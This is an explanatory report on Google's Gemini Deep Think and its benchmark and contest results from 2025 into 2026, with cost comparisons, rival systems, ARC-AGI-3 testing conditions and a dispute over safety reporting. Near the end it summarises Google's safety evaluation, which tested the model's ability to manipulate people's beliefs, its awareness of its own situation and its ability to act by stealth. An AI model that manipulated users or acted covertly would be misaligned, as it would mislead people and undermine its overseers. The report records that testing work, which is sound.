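At the ICPC finals in September, 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 programming problems. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, reported that Google's system solved 10 of them, enough for second place among the teams. The system competed remotely under the organisers' guidance and started 10 minutes late. It solved one problem that no university team did, about opening and closing a network of ducts to fill a set of reservoirs as fast as possible. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest*, reported that OpenAI's entry solved all 12.

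### What subscribers had received before

In August 2025, Google had already released an earlier version of Deep Think linked to the IMO medal. Logan Kilpatrick of Google first announced that subscribers were getting the gold-medal model, then corrected himself and said it was a faster variation (Willison, 2025). Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) explained that the gold-medal model took hours on complex problems and would go only to a small group of mathematicians and academics. In Google's evaluation, the subscribers' version reached bronze level on the same IMO problems.

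| Version of Deep Think | Result on the 2025 IMO problems | Who graded or reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, contest version (July 2025) | 35 of 42 points, or 83% (gold) | IMO coordinators |
| Gemini 2.5, subscribers' version (August 2025) | 61% (bronze) | Google |
| Gemini 3, subscribers' version (December 2025) | none given in the release post | – |

Epoch AI tested the August version in a study that Google commissioned but did not control. The model set records on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test, scoring 29% on the three lower tiers and 10% on the hardest. Epoch AI gave it two of the harder problems from the 2024 IMO, ten times each. It never solved either, although both were public before its training data ended.

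In one of the two problems, a snail must cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns, with monsters hidden in some of the cells. The snail returns to the start whenever it meets a monster, and the task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing. The answer is three. Deep Think gave that answer in four of its ten tries, each time with completely incorrect reasoning. IMO graders require a proof, but those four tries would have counted as correct on a test like HLE, which checks only final answers.

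Epoch AI did not consider the 2025 IMO very informative. Five of its problems were easy to medium by IMO standards and the sixth was extremely hard, so every AI system that reached gold got full marks on the first five and nothing on the sixth.

### What the claim of descent supports

The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini 3 Deep Think for Gemini Ultra subscribers* put Doshi's "builds on" in quotation marks, and the phrase did warrant caution. The medals show that Google's methods could produce excellent results under outside grading, given enough time and preparation, but not that the mode released in December could do the same. Doshi did not say which of the contest systems' training, instructions or computation it had inherited, and the August version had performed well below the gold-medal version. Gemini 3 was also a newer model than Gemini 2.5, so the December version could have been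 better than the August version or even the contest version. Google later reported gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO for Gemini 3 Deep Think itself, but only after an upgrade in February 2026.

The claim may help explain how Deep Think works. According to Lin and Cheng, several Gemini agents at the ICPC finals each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and then revised their work using all the attempts. Google did not say whether the Gemini 3 mode used this procedure. If it did, it worked much like Berman's and Pang's refinement systems.

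## How the scores were overtaken, December 2025 to December 2026

Deep Think's 45.1% was the highest verified ARC-AGI-2 score for less than three weeks. On 5 December 2025, the day after Google released the mode to subscribers, ARC Prize announced that it had verified a score of 54% for a refinement system by the AI start-up Poetiq. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also passed Deep Think's score later that month, and Johan Land, an independent researcher, reached 72.9% by early February 2026. Google then retook the lead with a new version of Deep Think.

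| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45.1% | about $77 (provisional) |
| Late November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| 5 December 2025 | Poetiq's system, with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | about $31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% (reported) | $1.90 (reported) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 (reported) |
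| Early February 2026 | Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, upgraded | 84.6% | $13.62 (reported) |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | $0.96 |

### Cheaper ways past 45.1%

Poetiq's result is the closest comparison for Deep Think because both started from Gemini 3 Pro. Poetiq's software raised the model's score by 23 points for about $30 more per puzzle, or roughly $131 per additional puzzle solved, compared with $544 for Deep Think. Poetiq's nine-point lead over Deep Think is only about 11 puzzles and could be partly luck, but its system would have been much cheaper even at an equal score. Poetiq also reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle, so the method did not depend on Google's model.

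In the same post, ARC Prize named Anthropic's Opus 4.5 the top verified commercial model, although Deep Think had scored 7.5 points higher and was already on sale. ARC Prize did not explain the choice, which it most likely made because it still regarded Deep Think's result as an unofficial preview. One day would have been very little time to retest the released version. Opus 4.5 was also better value, at about one thirty-fifth of Deep Think's provisional cost.

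GPT-5.2, a standard model, reportedly scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, beating Deep Think's November score at about a fortieth of the price. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 1.3 points higher, a difference of one or two puzzles, at eight times the cost of GPT-5.2. IntuitionLabs, a software company, pointed out that Poetiq's system had been the first verified above 50%, before GPT-5.2.

In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) describes a system that combines several models. It generates up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle, some by reasoning in text, some from pictures of the grids and some by writing code. Three judge models each read all the candidates' reasoning side by side and choose a first and a second answer. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one, and the system submits the two grids with the most points.

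The system uses judges because the most common answer to a hard puzzle is often wrong. On the public puzzles, the judges solved seven more test inputs than a majority vote would have, and they accounted for 13% of the system's total cost. Land also found that asking models to revise their answers repeatedly made the candidate answers more alike and lowered the score. This conflicts with the refinement systems of Berman and Poetiq, but it fits Mike Knoop's suspicion in November that reasoning systems were not searching widely enough.

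### The February 2026 upgrade

In February 2026, Google released what it called a major upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think. It reported scores of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation verified, and 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. AI Ultra subscribers got the new version immediately, and for the first time, selected researchers, engineers and companies could apply to use it from their own software.

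The name concealed a change of model. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro shortly afterwards, and Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, reported that the new Deep Think was a way of running that model. The rise from 45.1% to 84.6% therefore combines a better base model with whatever Google had changed in the mode itself. The standard models' scores help to separate the two:

| | Standard model | Deep Think | Difference |
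|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 31.1% | 45.1% | 14.0 points |
| February 2026 | 77.1% | 84.6% | 7.5 points |
| Change | +46.0 points | +39.5 points | −6.5 points |

The standard model's score rose by more than Deep Think's, so in points it accounts for all of Deep Think's rise. Deep Think's lead over the standard model fell by almost half, but the standard model already solved 77% of the puzzles by February, which left less to gain. The lead was equal to 20% of the puzzles the standard model failed in November and 33% in February, so by that measure Deep Think had become more effective. Neither figure is precise, because the February lead is only nine puzzles and Google did not say in its post whether the new version could run code on this test, as the old one did.

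The extra computation had also become cheaper. If the reported $13.62 is right, Deep Think cost about $169 more for each additional puzzle it solved beyond Gemini 3.1 Pro's total, less than a third of the November figure. That was still expensive, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than three-quarters of the set for under a dollar a puzzle.

It is unclear why the base model improved so much in three months. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost only 15 cents more per task than Gemini 3 Pro, so longer reasoning is an unlikely explanation unless Google had cut its prices. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to the older model's card for its training data. More training on ARC-like puzzles could explain some of the gain, as ARC Prize had warned in December.

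On HLE, Deep Think gained 7.4 points, or about 185 questions, far more than sampling error would produce. Mowshowitz thought Gemini 3.1 Pro had captured most of the new Deep Think's gains, but found it hard to be sure because Google published different benchmarks for the two.

### The dispute over the safety report

In November, Google had held Deep Think back so that safety testers could try it first. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published that month, was named for the standard model. The framework is Google's set of procedures for severe risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. It also includes exploratory work on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

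For each risk, Google sets critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and a lower alert threshold as a buffer. Google DeepMind says it tests models at regular intervals and when it detects a significant jump in capability.

Google published no safety results when it released the upgraded Deep Think in February. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, asked whether he had missed the report and wrote that, after such a jump in capabilities, it "seems nuts if they just didn't do one". His larger worry was that companies attract criticism for the risks they disclose, so if a company that publishes nothing escapes criticism, others will learn to do the same.

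Google corrected its first statement. According to Mowshowitz, it then said that the increase in capability was not large enough for the framework to require a new report, but that it had run additional safety tests and would share the results soon. Mowshowitz found both the claim and the delay unacceptable. The claim is hard to reconcile with a near-doubling of the score on the benchmark Google was advertising. Grid puzzles are a poor measure of whether a model can help with a weapon or a cyberattack, which is a reason to publish the results of tests that do measure it.

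Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that the critics were missing the point because intelligence is now "a function of inference compute", or test-time compute. The same model can perform very differently at its lowest and highest reasoning settings, and anyone willing to write software that runs it many times can improve its performance further. Most companies had designed their safety frameworks in about 2023, before this was possible on a large scale. Brown proposed that they measure what a model can do at a stated level of spending, for instance with $1,000 of computation and very good supporting software. He said that if Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro that way, releasing Deep Think would probably not have changed the safety picture much.

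The ARC-AGI-2 results support part of this argument. Poetiq had beaten the first Deep Think using a model that anyone could buy, and Land had come within 12 points of the second. Mowshowitz replied that Google still had tests to do even if Brown was right. If outsiders could build software as good as Deep Think's, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with software of that kind before releasing the model. If Deep Think's software was better, it needed its own tests. Much of the difficulty also lies in working out how to spend $1,000 usefully on one question, so a product that does this automatically gives more people access to the result.

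Brown's example had another weakness. Both of them had at first assumed that the new Deep Think was Gemini 3 Pro with better software. It ran on a new base model that the public could not yet use, so outsiders could not have matched it just by spending more on the old one. This does not undermine Brown's general proposal, which Brown later developed in an essay and an interview. Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* summarises them. Brown argued for plotting a model's performance against the computation it uses, in safety tests as well as in benchmarks.

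Google published its results later in February, in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind had run a full evaluation that concentrated on Deep Think mode, and it concluded that the model reached none of the critical levels:

- **CBRN weapons:** Deep Think gave highly accurate and usable information, but its instructions for critical stages were not new or complete enough to help a poorly or moderately resourced attacker significantly.
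- **Cyberattacks:** Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had. Deep Think did considerably worse than the standard mode once Google took cost into account, and showed no sign of greater ability even with a lot of computation.
- **Manipulation:** Deep Think changed people's beliefs more effectively than a comparison without AI, with odds up to 3.6 times as high, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro.
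- **AI research:** On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, Deep Think averaged 1.27 on a scale adjusted to human performance, against 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94.
- **Misalignment:** Deep Think succeeded almost every time on three tests of awareness of its own situation that no earlier model had solved consistently. It was inconsistent on others, and no better than Gemini 3 Pro at acting by stealth.

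The cyber result comes closest to what Brown had asked for, and it goes against the assumption that more computation always makes a model more dangerous. But Google DeepMind did not say how much it had spent, so nobody can place the result on the kind of curve Brown wanted. The RE-Bench comparison has the same flaw as the headline ARC-AGI-2 comparison, because it compares the new model in Deep Think mode with the old model without it. Mowshowitz considered the summaries much better than nothing, but still a very poor precedent for a model that might be among the most capable in the world.

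### ARC-AGI-2 at the end of 2026

ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 between July and November 2026. GPT-6.2 leads with 95.8%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 93.8%. Those gaps amount to two or three puzzles, too few to rank the models. All three scored well above the 75% that people averaged on the tasks they tried, which the February Deep Think had already passed. Inkling 2 Mini, a small model from Thinking Machines, scored 49.3% in November, four points above Deep Think's score a year earlier.

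These are all scores on the semi-private set. The foundation's annual contest is stricter, because entries run offline on the private set. ARC Prize also requires contestants to publish their code and rules out commercial models such as GPT and Claude. The 2025 winner scored 24%.

The foundation announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85%, the contest's target, and that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score and reports that Chen won the grand prize. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had promised that prize to the top entry, whatever its score, in what was to be the test's last year as an official contest.

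*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a highly ranked entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard with modest hardware, using four graphics cards for twelve hours. Several copies of an open model each write and test programs for a puzzle in separate workspaces, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The model has 176 billion parameters, so Frieder removed parts of it and stored the rest at three bits per number to make it fit. Frieder attributes the score to many such choices together rather than to any single one.

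According to ARC Prize, contest entries have a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. Deep Think's provisional cost of $77 per puzzle was more than 180 times as much for half of Chen's score, though the contest figure covers rented hardware and Deep Think's covers tokens at retail prices. The private set also rules out leakage through a provider's servers, but not the broader overfitting that ARC Prize had described.

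### The standing of HLE and GPQA Diamond

Scores on GPQA Diamond already had almost no room to improve at launch, and Google did not mention the test when it announced the February upgrade. Researchers were still using its questions in experiments in October 2026. A test can remain useful for that purpose after it can no longer separate the leading models.

HLE was still more useful for comparing models. Deep Think's score of 48.4%, which Google listed first among the benchmark results in its February announcement, was far enough below the ceiling of 74% to 85% for better models to pull ahead.

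### ARC-AGI-3

By the time models had mastered ARC-AGI-2, the foundation already had a replacement, ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the test also compares how many actions a model and a typical person need to finish a level.

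The games at first restored the gap between people and machines. People can solve all of them, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The gap lasted about half a year, until September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% under one testing condition and 62.7% under another.

The conditions differ in what the model can remember between moves. With the foundation's standard software, it keeps only the notes it writes. With a "provider adapter", it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and the software condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued in July for allowing both features. All the standard scores below, and the adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, come from Faisal. Claude Fable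 5.2's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's results and was presumably achieved with an adapter.

| Model | Standard software | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The choice of condition changes which model comes first. It can also matter more than the amount of reasoning. With the adapter and reasoning set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7%, far above its best result with the standard software. The adapter runs also cost less. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to a widely shared comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two scores came from different conditions. ARC Prize now reports both conditions with labels. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4, a test of whether models can come up with new ideas,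 in early 2027.
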